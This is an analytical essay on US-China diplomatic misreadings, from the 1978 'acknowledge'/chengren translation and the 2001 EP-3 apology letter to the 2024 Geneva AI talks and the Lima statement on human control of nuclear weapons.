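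Interagency rivalries and second-guessing by Congress limit what an American delegation can offer, according to the publisher's description of the book by Solomon and Quinney. A Chinese official may think an American waiting for clearance is stalling, or mistake a changed position for bad faith when another department has won an internal argument. Pye thought Chinese officials would exploit American impatience. If they see a delegation hurrying to finish before a summit, they may also overestimate how badly it needs a deal. American legalism, the habit of arguing from exact facts and wording, can look like a way of avoiding responsibility.

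### Culture or circumstances

There is only weak evidence that the Chinese habits come from Chinese culture. Solomon's record covers 1967 to 1984 and features a few powerful leaders. Pye's informants were foreigners who wanted contracts. Neither is a good guide to a Chinese AI official in 2026, who may have trained as an engineer and never dealt with Americans before. Survey experiments can use larger and newer samples, but they also don't easily separate culture from circumstances.

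The old accounts also contradict each other. American ambassadors who negotiated with China in the 1950s said their opponents ignored written commitments when it suited them. Henry Kissinger, who dealt with Chinese leaders in the 1970s, found them "meticulously reliable". By then the two countries had acquired a common adversary in the Soviet Union, though Chinese culture had not been transformed. Kissinger also wrote that the Chinese did not haggle and reached their bottom line quickly, whereas Solomon described them as dragging talks out. An official who had read both could take almost anything a Chinese delegation did as confirming one of them.

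American negotiators have also put principles before details, a practice often associated with Chinese negotiators. In the mid-1950s, Beijing wanted a practical meeting, a conference of foreign ministers, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles insisted that both sides first renounce force in the Taiwan area. Beijing refused because it believed this would mean accepting two Chinas, and the conference never took place.

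The abstract of Solomon's study, as reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books, describes the Chinese style as "distinctive, but not unique" and traces it partly to Western diplomacy and to Marxist-Leninist practice learned from the Soviet Union. Bureaucratic interests may explain much of the rest, since a junior official in any country is safer repeating an approved principle than improvising a concession. Expecting a cultural pattern can also cause misreadings. An American who has learned to expect extreme opening demands from China may dismiss one that Beijing will not give up.

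### "Acknowledge" and *chengren*

On 15 December 1978 Carter announced that the United States and China would establish diplomatic relations on 1 January. In the English text of their communiqué, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position that there is but one China", of which Taiwan is part. Washington meant that it was aware of the position but did not endorse it. The Chinese text of the earlier Shanghai Communiqué had used *renshi dao* (认识到), "to be aware of", for "acknowledges". The new Chinese text used *chengren* (承认), which is closer to "recognise" and can imply agreement.

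Carter's advisers did not notice the change in the Chinese text. In *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, a White House memorandum of 3 January, Oksenberg (1979) explained that he and his colleagues had worked entirely from the English during the "hectic days" before the announcement. According to notes by State Department historians, Stapleton Roy, an American diplomat in Beijing, had spotted the change late on 15 December. His office did not tell Vance or Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, because Chinese officials had given assurances that the change had no substantive significance, several dictionaries supported them, the announcement was imminent, and the two sides had negotiated the text in English.

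Later American accounts are harsher. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Beijing's "One China Principle" and the U.S. "One China Policy"* (2026) calls the choice of *chengren* for "acknowledge" a "deliberate mistranslation". CCP Watch (2017) found the same translation in the Chinese versions of three of five other countries' communiqués, and also considers it deliberate. The pattern does suggest a policy. But Oksenberg thought Washington could cite Britain's communiqué as a precedent in its own defence, because the British also translated *chengren* as "acknowledge".

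Chinese leaders probably did not misread this as American acceptance of their claim to Taiwan. The United States had told them it would go on selling arms to the island, and they established relations while stating that they "absolutely could not agree" to the sales. Both governments knew that the underlying disagreement was real.

The wording is harder to classify because deliberate ambiguity requires both sides to know about the difference, and in December the president's senior advisers did not. By early January they did, and Brzezinski approved the argument that the English text expressed the American view. When a Senate committee noticed the discrepancy, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher assured it that the United States adhered only to the English text. From then on the two texts worked as deliberate ambiguity, although Washington had not planned it. The Chinese assurance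 might have been insincere if the officials who gave it already intended to use *chengren* as evidence of American consent, but none of these documents shows whether they did.

### The collision of April 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 100 kilometres off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese military airfield, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

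At first the Americans could not get an answer from Chinese officials. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, a senior State Department official, recalled that Prueher asked for a meeting at about 8 a.m. and got one at 7 p.m. Johnson later heard that most of China's leaders had spent the morning planting trees for Arbor Day, and the foreign ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre. Prueher attributed the delay to Chinese officials' preference for agreeing on a plan before they talk to anybody. The silence was probably not a calculated insult, even if an American might have taken it as one.

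When Beijing did not reply, Johnson and his colleagues decided to publish a short statement seeking the early release of the crew and plane. In *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, Tang (2009), then China's foreign minister, cites an announcement that the US Pacific Command posted that afternoon as an example of American skill at manipulating public opinion. If Johnson and Tang are describing the same decision, Tang probably misread the American motive, and accounts from both sides provide the evidence. But he also complained that the announcement did not mention the missing pilot, a grievance that did not depend on misreading American motives.

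The word "accident" may have caused another misunderstanding. Secretary of State Colin Powell insisted on calling the collision an "accident" rather than an "incident" to show that he did not think China had tried to bring the plane down. But when Johnson discussed the crisis with the Chinese diplomat He Yafei, the diplomat pointed out that the Americans had also used the word "accident" for their 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. Chinese officials could therefore have taken Powell's reassurance as an excuse they had heard before.

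The bargaining then turned to an American letter. Tang describes six drafts.

| Draft | When (April 2001) | What it contained, according to Tang | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5th, evening | "Concern" for the loss of the pilot | Rejected |
| Second | 6th, morning | Regret to Wang's family and comrades, but a refusal to apologise for the "accident" | Sent back |
| Third | 6th, evening | An improved text that Americans called final and said President George W. Bush had approved | Asked for changes |
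| Fourth | 7th, noon | An apology to the Chinese people, with a demand for the plane's removal by 7 May | Sent back |
| Fifth | 8th, evening | "Very sorry", thanks for the crew's treatment, and no date for the plane | Basically satisfied |
| Sixth | 8th, evening | Small changes of wording | Accepted |

The Americans replaced their "final" text within a day, which gave Chinese officials good reason to doubt them the next time they called a text final. Solomon had warned against doing this. Tang attributes each new draft to Chinese pressure.

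Johnson remembered the negotiations differently, telling ADST that the process "virtually stopped" when Jiang left for Latin America because Chinese leaders had not delegated the matter. But according to Tang, Jiang put Hu Jintao in charge before leaving, and Chinese diplomats held eleven rounds of talks with Prueher between 5 and 10 April. At least some of what Washington saw as paralysis was therefore Chinese diplomats holding out for better wording.

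In the final letter, the Americans said they were "very sorry" for the loss suffered by Wang's family and the Chinese people, and "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. Tang's language experts concluded that "sorry" is an apology when one government says it to another. Time's *How a U.S. 'Apology' Was 'Found' in Translation* explains that Washington had refused to use *daoqian*, a formal apology that accepts blame. Washington also issued its own Chinese version of the letter. Accounts differ on which Chinese phrases the translations used. The Carnegie Council's *Should States Apologize?* gives different phrases from those in Time's article, but finds them ambiguous about blame.

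The ambiguity was clearly deliberate. In the second draft, the United States had told Beijing that it would not apologise, and Prueher had discussed the difference between "regret" and "sorry" at length with Chinese diplomats, so each side knew what the other would say at home. *Apologizing to China*, a linguistic study based on off-the-record interviews with American officials, also finds that the ambiguity was strategic. Tang's description of the document as a "letter of apology" is therefore poor evidence that he misunderstood it.

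The letter left unresolved a real disagreement over whether American planes may conduct surveillance off China's coast, outside its territorial waters. Washington thinks they may, and Beijing thinks they need its permission. The flights resumed soon after the crew went home.

Chinese officials understood that the American position could shift when a different department took charge. Once the crew was free, the Defense Department took over the talks about the plane and adopted a harsher tone. Prueher told The Wire China that Chinese officials had privately offered to let the plane fly out at the end of May. When they asked him what was going on, he replied that there had been a change in Washington. Tang also attributes the new approach to a conflict between the State and Defense departments. Johnson saw a similar split in China when the foreign ministry promised access to the crew and the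 military delayed it. He concluded that the ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the armed forces, so the ministry may have made the promise sincerely.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

Both sides wanted the 2001 letter to end a crisis, and it did so within days. The pledge that Xi and President Barack Obama announced in September 2015 was meant to govern conduct for years. Each government promised not to steal trade secrets by computer, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with such theft in May 2014, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions before Xi arrived.

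In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that the Chinese groups it tracked were breaking into far fewer networks, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was violating the pledge. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

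Compliance with the pledge is hard to judge because it depends on the purpose of a theft. A jet engine design could be stolen to help an air force, which the pledge permits, or to help an airliner manufacturer, which it forbids. In China the same state-owned group may supply both. American officials regard spying for national security as normal and spying for companies as cheating. Many Chinese officials see economic strength as part of national security, and they knew from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that American agencies had spied on foreign companies. The two governments may therefore have disagreed from the start about which thefts counted, although the pledge's wording left less room for dispute than *chengren* did.

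Xi's 2015 pledge may also have been insincere, made to avoid sanctions before a summit. Or he may have meant it but seen less reason to keep it once the United States began imposing tariffs in 2018, since good behaviour no longer protected China from economic punishment. The Chinese military was moving its cyber units under a new command at the time of the fall in hacking, and American officials who saw that fall as proof that Chinese aims had changed may have misread the reorganisation. The question can't be settled without the orders that Chinese hackers received, but the public evidence of repeated theft makes full compliance hard to believe.

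### Calls that nobody answered

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, lists two publicly known crisis lines between the countries. The first, set up in 1998, links Beijing and Washington, and the second, added in 2008, links the two militaries. Chinese leaders have often been hard to reach in a crisis, through these lines or otherwise:

- May 1999: after American aircraft bombed the embassy in Belgrade, President Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang, who did not take a call until 14 May, about a week later.
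- April 2001: the foreign ministry did not respond to Prueher for most of the first day. Later that week Qian Qichen, a vice premier, was "not available" for a call from Powell.
- February 2023: after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on the 4th, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

China's silences in 2001 and 2023 probably had different causes. On the first day in 2001, officials were away or had not agreed on what to say. In 2023, China's defence ministry said publicly that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue, so the refusal to talk was a signal. In U.S.-China Nexus' *When Countries Ghost Each Other* (2026), the researcher Lunting Wu describes such refusals as a "unilateral and purposeful act", which a government may use when it thinks another has violated its interests. An American who assumed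 that Chinese officials were disorganised in 2023, as in 2001, would have misread that signal.

A government may also refuse one channel but continue to communicate through another. In the week when Qian was unavailable by telephone, he and Powell exchanged letters. A letter gives a government time to agree on an answer that a leader may have to improvise on the telephone.

The two governments also disagree about what crisis lines are for. Americans tend to see them as safety equipment that matters most when relations are worst. Chinese leaders have more often treated contact as something the other side can lose through its conduct. They also have a practical reason for caution, because a line that makes American surveillance near China safer also makes it easier to continue, and Tang wanted the flights to stop.

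Ruhl cites one case in which a call seems to have helped. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack around the time of the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States was going to attack. If Washington had no such plan, the Chinese fear was a misreading. But the evidence for both the fear and the assurance comes from Americans, and a government planning an attack might have offered the same assurance. Nobody outside China knows how much it calmed Chinese commanders.

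### Nuclear vocabulary and the meaning of openness

Nuclear specialists needed a joint glossary because even their central term, "deterrence", did not translate neatly. The usual Chinese word, *weishe* (威慑), can also suggest intimidation, so an American who said his country's forces were only for deterrence could sound as if he were admitting to coercion. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published an English-Chinese glossary. It made it easier to tell a dispute about nuclear policy from a poor translation, though it could not settle such disputes.

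Transparency has been a more lasting source of suspicion. The United States has a much larger nuclear arsenal than China and has often urged China to reveal more about its own. A strong country can both reassure and deter others by showing its forces. A weaker country that relies on hiding a small number of missiles may fear that openness would help an enemy destroy them. Chinese officials have therefore preferred to be open about their intentions, citing China's promise since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Americans can mistake China's secrecy about its forces for evidence of aggressive plans, and Chinese officials can mistake a request for reassurance for an attempt to find targets. Both suspicions are understandable, because secrecy can hide aggression and published information can help an attacker.

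### Which lessons apply to AI

Before either government announces an AI agreement, someone with authority should compare the English and Chinese texts and report any difference to the people approving it. In 1978, an American diplomat noticed before Carter announced normalization that the two texts differed over the word "acknowledge", but did not report it. AI terms such as *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", leave at least as much room for such differences.

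Delegates should also ask whom a promise binds. In 2001, China's foreign ministry could not guarantee access to the crew of a US Navy plane, and the State Department lost control of the talks about the plane. The same problem could arise if the US Treasury promised restraint by intelligence agencies, or if a Chinese ministry promised it on behalf of the military. Private AI companies make this harder, because either government could deny responsibility for a company's AI agent more plausibly than Washington could have for a Navy plane.

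Deliberate ambiguity is less useful in AI negotiations than it was in 2001. The "very sorry" letter worked because each side could interpret it differently and neither had to act on the wording afterward. Like the cyber pledge, a promise to test models or restrain AI agents requires repeated action, and vague wording would leave both governments arguing over each new case. Ambiguity may still help them end a quarrel over a particular event if they have already stopped the damage.

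Some of the earlier successes depended on conditions that AI negotiations lack. In 1978 both governments wanted support against the Soviet Union, which gave them a reason to set Taiwan aside. Criminals who misuse AI threaten both countries, but not on the scale of a rival superpower. Prueher thought China's response in 2001 was more measured because it hoped to host the Olympics and join the World Trade Organization. Both governments could also see the damaged plane, and they had 11 days to argue about a letter, whereas they might have only minutes to respond to an AI incident.

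Exchanging AI methods can give away technical knowledge, whereas showing a rival where a missile is does not teach the rival how to build one. In AI, the stronger side therefore also has a reason for secrecy. If American officials refuse to share, Chinese officials may see a plan for domination when the Americans only want to protect their lead. Americans may likewise suspect a hidden weapon when Chinese officials only want to conceal weak testing.

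## The 2023 and 2024 talks: the Geneva meeting and the nuclear pledge

The Biden administration held one official meeting with China devoted to AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents agreed on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. American officials tend to remember Geneva as a disappointment and Lima as a modest success, although the same leaders held office both times and were still arguing about chips.

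### What each government planned and reported

Biden and Xi approved AI talks at Woodside in November 2023. Their foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold them, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. American officials played down the meeting to reporters. They wanted to exchange views on technical risks and were not seeking particular deliverables, Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported. They also ruled out joint work on frontier research and said that American "technology protection policies", which include export controls, were not negotiable, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024).

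Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing joined international discussions of AI mainly to gain insight and influence and to look like a responsible power. A meeting could serve both purposes without any agreement about a particular risk.

Each government published its own summary the day after the meeting. The table compares the White House text with the Chinese foreign ministry's, as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

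| Subject | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A widely accepted framework, with the UN in the leading role |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" |
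| Next steps | Open lines of communication, as part of managing competition | Carrying out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government left the other's complaint out of its summary. White House spokesperson Adrienne Watson complained of China's misuse of AI but did not specify the type, according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). The article mentions China's digital surveillance and American lawmakers' fears of political deepfakes. Axios had reported that Chinese election interference might come up. A Chinese official who read only the public text could not have told which of these Washington wanted stopped, though the delegates presumably heard more.

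The Chinese complaint was more specific, and it was harsher in Chinese than in English translation. The ministry wrote *xianzhi daya* (限制打压), and *daya* is closer to "suppression" than to "pressure". The state-run newspaper Global Times used "suppression" in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, and cited observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition. The milder translation is unlikely to have misled the American delegates, who had heard the protest in person, but an American who read only that translation might have underestimated the strength of the complaint.

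Neither summary mentions nuclear weapons or sets a date for another meeting. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes that the session had no significant results but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. They did not hold a second session while Biden was president.

### Who went to Geneva

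A common account of the failure is that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. Singer gives one version. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give another in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, calling the meeting a "mismatch" in which political and foreign policy officials steered the discussion towards trade. They also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's summary mentions.

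The official lists of participants do not fit this account well. Both governments named the same six Chinese bodies:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission

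Only the first and last of these deal mainly with foreign policy. The Cyberspace Administration had written China's only binding national rules on AI at the time. The American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Their leaders, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, were technology policy specialists rather than technical experts.

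The lists name only institutions, so they do not show whether the science ministry sent an AI researcher or an official who handles its foreign contacts. It is also unclear who did most of the talking. Before the meeting, the South China Morning Post named only the foreign ministry and the planning commission as Chinese participants, which may have helped create the impression that the delegation had no specialists.

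The two sides differed in who led them. Yang Tao, who chaired for China, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The legal scholar Karman Lucero explains the choice in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. American officials saw the dialogue as a way to discuss particular dangers that their government could manage or regulate. Chinese leaders saw it first as part of US-China relations and only second as a discussion of AI. They considered such talks too important to leave to technical experts or company heads, who had lost much of their freedom to speak since China's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022.

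If Lucero is right, Beijing may have sent a diplomat because it took the talks seriously as a political matter. An American who saw the choice as a sign that Beijing wasn't serious would have misread it. However, Lucero is an American observer and does not quote the Chinese officials who chose the delegation.

Lucero's explanation also affects which remedy would work. MacCarthy and Schonander advise both countries to send senior officials together with real experts. This would help if the Chinese delegation lacked people who could discuss testing, but much less if its experts were already there and had instructions from leaders who regarded chips and safety as one subject.

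The American delegation may have sent an unclear signal too by including the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls that Washington had declared non-negotiable. The department had a reason to attend that was unrelated to the controls, because it also housed the new US AI Safety Institute. Still, a Chinese delegate could reasonably have thought that the people responsible for the controls had come to hear about them.

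### Chips, safety and motives

Under a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease its export controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer writes that the United States rejected such a deal in 2024, but neither government's summary records such an offer. The Chinese summary does contain a protest, but Beijing could have protested against US policy without offering anything in exchange for a change.

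Such a deal would be hard to make fair. Washington could not recover the chips once Chinese companies had installed them, but Beijing could drop its safety measures at any time, and American officials might not find out. For Beijing, accepting safety limits while the chip controls remained would mean a second set of restrictions with nothing in return.

Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Americans arrived with high hopes, although officials had announced modest aims. The officials may have understated their aims to keep expectations low, or the participants may remember their hopes as higher than they were. They also said the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

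Former American officials disagree about why. Center, who took part, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese were professional and courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan thinks the Chinese were less preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AGI) than Americans were, so talk of losing control of AI seemed abstract to them. He told the Los Angeles Times that in private Xi and Wang were convinced the two countries needed some form of cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and also went to Geneva, doubts that Beijing was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks.

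If Sullivan is right, the Chinese delegates said roughly what they thought, and the two sides disagreed about how near the danger was, but if Remler is right, the delegates were partly pretending. Their behaviour in the meeting would have looked much the same either way. American assumptions may also have made sincere indifference hard to recognise. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newspaper that many people in the American AI world can't believe China is not focused on AGI and wonder whether its emphasis on practical applications hides a secret programme.

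Later events slightly favour Sullivan's explanation. Center said in 2026 that Chinese leaders had begun to speak more openly about safety and that more Chinese researchers took the risks seriously. The Los Angeles Times reported alarm in both capitals that spring over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. People who had thought a danger remote would probably worry more as it came closer. But a government that had only pretended to be unconcerned might also change its position once it felt threatened.

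#### Was the complaint about chips a diversion?

The Center's interpretation implies that the Chinese used complaints about export controls to avoid a serious discussion of risk. But Chinese leaders made the same complaint in other settings, which is the strongest evidence that it was not merely a diversion. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that Xi devoted much of his opening remarks at the Lima summit to technology and condemned "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's own description of its controls. Xi agreed to the nuclear pledge at the same summit, so he was not using the complaint to avoid discussing AI there. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that Chinese officials at every level had objected to the controls, in public and in private.

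The controls also did real harm. Remler himself noted that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories had complained about a shortage of computing power. Chinese delegates therefore had good reason to raise the controls even if they took AI risks seriously. The evidence shows that their grievance was genuine, but they could still have welcomed a subject that used up the time, so it is unclear why they spent so much of the meeting on it.

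#### Was the talk of risk a trap?

According to Lucero, many Chinese experts on AI governance considered the American approach disingenuous or a gambit to lock China into second place. The risks seemed distant to them, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Sullivan similarly says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

They were right that Washington wanted to stay ahead. Sullivan said in Lima that the controls had "enhanced our innovation edge", and later wrote that he had worked hard to keep the American lead in AI. In 2026, Center advised American negotiators not to forget that the United States "must lead in all facets of AI".

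This does not show that the talks were a means to that end. Washington had introduced its main chip controls in October 2022, a year before Woodside, and defended them openly, so it did not need safety talks to disguise them. The published American plan for Geneva did not ask China to accept any limits on its models. A year after leaving office, when he no longer had a negotiation to win, Sullivan was still urging both governments to discuss terrorist misuse and misaligned AI.

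A suspicious Chinese analyst could reply that an exchange of views was only the first step. Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, has since argued that AI safety agreements should place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, as MacCarthy and Schonander report. This is one former official's opinion from 2026, not evidence of the instructions for Geneva, but it does show that the suspicion was not absurd. The suspicion has also lasted. Before the 2026 talks, a social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety discussions could become another attempt at containment, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

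#### A verdict on Geneva

The dispute over the agenda was mainly a real disagreement rather than a misreading. Washington wanted to discuss AI risks separately from chips, and Beijing did not. Each side knew enough about the other's position to expect this, because American officials had announced that the export controls on chips were not negotiable and China had protested against them for more than a year.

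The two sides probably misread some of each other's motives as well. Chinese officials who thought the Americans had invented their safety concerns to hold China back were probably wrong, and so were Americans who thought the chip complaint was only a tactic. But the evidence is incomplete in both cases. In the first, the claim that Chinese officials saw a trap comes from Sullivan, and the experts Lucero describes may not have advised the delegation. In the second, the Americans' inferences are well documented, but the Chinese instructions are not. The Chinese record of the meeting consists of the ministry's short summary and comment in state media, and the participants quoted here by name are all American.

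Center in effect accused Beijing of not meaning its promise at Woodside to discuss AI risk, but Sullivan's account of Xi and Wang suggests the promise was sincere. It may have been too vague to test. The White House described the Woodside agreement as a decision to bring government experts together to address the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese summary of the Geneva meeting refers only to an "important consensus". Vague terms could have helped the presidents agree, but this does not qualify as deliberate ambiguity because there is no evidence that both governments knew they understood the terms differently.

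Ryan Hass, who called the meeting "shambolic", said on the Brookings podcast that the two sides should agree on an agenda before they meet again. Preparation might have produced matching delegation heads, a time limit on the argument about chips, and a short list of risks for the specialists, but it would not have given either government a reason to change its chip policy.

### The nuclear proposal before Woodside

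In a speech in June 2023, well before the Geneva meeting, Sullivan called for a global accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In the same speech he announced a renewed effort to draw China into arms control.

The United States had already committed itself to this principle. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It had made a similar commitment jointly with Britain and France, and in February 2023 it included another in its Political Declaration on military AI, which it hoped other countries would endorse.

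Press reports before the Woodside summit suggested that China was ready to agree. The South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources who said Biden and Xi were set to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. In Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks cites this report and an expert at the German Marshall Fund who had said China was interested in discussing norms for AI. Deeks thinks the administration tried to build on that interest. The summit produced neither a pledge nor formal talks on the subject, only an understanding that Sullivan and Wang would keep discussing it.

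American officials may have mistaken China's general interest in AI norms for willingness to make a nuclear commitment, but the evidence for this is thin. The optimistic prediction came from anonymous sources, who might have been Chinese, and an administration can propose something ambitious without expecting to get it.

Around the same time, Washington removed the nuclear clause from its Political Declaration. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, explained the change at the United Nations on 13 November 2023, two days before the summit. Jenkins said that many governments had welcomed the clause, but consultations had shown that the subject needed much more discussion. The administration took the clause out so that it "did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse". As Deeks points out, it is not clear which governments objected or why, but China was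 not the only one to hesitate.

Governments disagreed about the nuclear wording, and Washington dealt with the disagreement by removing it. The American policy still stood, and the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, had reaffirmed it earlier that month. A Chinese official who compared the two versions might have concluded that Washington was backing away from a promise it wanted Beijing to make, but nothing suggests that anyone in Beijing did. The deletion was not deliberate ambiguity, because the final text contains no nuclear wording to interpret.

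### Why China did not agree sooner

Many Americans thought the proposal was easy to accept. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" in remarks that the center republished in May 2024. China could have had several reasons for its reluctance, but anyone who shared this view might have taken it as a sign that China wanted to give AI a role in launching nuclear weapons.

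Soon after the Woodside summit, Deeks offered three explanations for the lack of an agreement. The two countries had hardly discussed military AI with each other, so even a nonbinding statement was ambitious. The United States had already bound itself, so China would get nothing new in return for agreeing. And Chinese officials may have thought less of the proposal because it was American, a bias known as reactive devaluation.

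Deeks presents reactive devaluation only as a possibility, and two later events make it look less important without ruling it out. In September 2024, nearly 100 countries attended a conference on military AI in Seoul, which adopted a text calling for human control over nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, China accepted a similar statement directly from the United States. If the American label had been the main problem, China would probably have found the Seoul text easier to accept. However, South Korea is an American ally, so Chinese officials may not have considered that text neutral either.

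Deeks's second explanation raises a difficulty for signalling theory. A country that restrains itself without asking for anything in return gives fairly good evidence that it favours the restraint, but it also has less left to offer in a negotiation. Chinese officials could have fully believed the American commitment and still seen no reason to reward it.

In his essay, Sullivan adds that the Chinese are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Talks with Washington on AI and nuclear weapons would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. This could explain a delay, but China was evidently willing to show that difference in the end.

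China may also have been wary of nuclear talks in general. It had about 500 nuclear warheads in early 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile, according to estimates in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Because China was expanding its much smaller arsenal, it had reason to avoid any discussion that could lead to limits on warhead numbers. Sullivan's 2023 speech had already linked the AI proposal with arms control.

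This explanation fits the wider pattern better than reactive devaluation alone. If China had objected only to the AI clause, it should have been more willing to discuss other ways to reduce nuclear risk. But the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reports that China had not responded to a broader set of American proposals. On 2 May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean called human control "an extremely important norm". Eleven days later, an American spokesperson would not confirm that it would be a priority at Geneva. By November, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months.

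Chinese officials who saw the sentence as a first step towards other commitments read Washington correctly. Sullivan said in Lima that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". Any who expected the next step to be a limit on warheads may have read too much into the sentence. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which means avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. But he did so only after the agreement, when a reporter asked.

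The evidence therefore suggests that the failure at Woodside came mostly from a disagreement about the wider nuclear relationship. There is little evidence that Beijing wanted machines to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reactive devaluation and concern for Russia may have contributed, but it is impossible to say how much without Chinese records.

### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. China's official summary made the same point, so unlike after Geneva, both governments reported a specific result. It was the first time China had made such a statement with the United States. Sullivan has said the statement took more than a year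 to negotiate, though in a PBS interview he said nearly a year.

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position since refusing the Seoul text. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he would not explain Chinese decisions and said only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside". Part of the answer may be that the Lima sentence covers much less than the earlier versions.

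| Text | What people must control | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | None required |
| US Political Declaration, February 2023 | All actions critical to informing and executing a government's decision | Did not endorse it |
| US Political Declaration, November 2023 | No nuclear clause | Did not endorse it |
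| Seoul text, September 2024 | "All actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons | Did not sign it |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Agreed |

Suppose an AI system studies satellite data and reports incoming missiles. A president has ten minutes to respond and orders a nuclear strike. The Lima sentence requires only that a person make the decision. The American policy of 2022 also requires human involvement in the steps that inform the decision, including the warning. If another AI system then sent the launch instructions to submarines, it would be helping to execute the decision, a step that the American policy covers and the Lima sentence does not mention.

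China may therefore have refused the broad wording and accepted the narrow one, perhaps because it wanted to keep AI in its warning systems or avoid promises about procedures that it keeps secret. The difference in wording does not show which, and China may equally have preferred a statement between two presidents to one drafted by a conference. But the difference weakens the account in which Beijing rejected an idea in September and accepted the same idea in November.

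Some American descriptions make the agreement sound broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes many systems besides those used to make the final decision. Sullivan told PBS that they had agreed "as a matter of policy" to ensure that the decision would never pass to an AI, but in the published sentence the presidents only affirmed the need for human control over it. If American officials believed the broader version and then discovered AI in a Chinese early-warning system, they could accuse Beijing of breaking a promise it never made. Chinese officials could make the same error about American systems.

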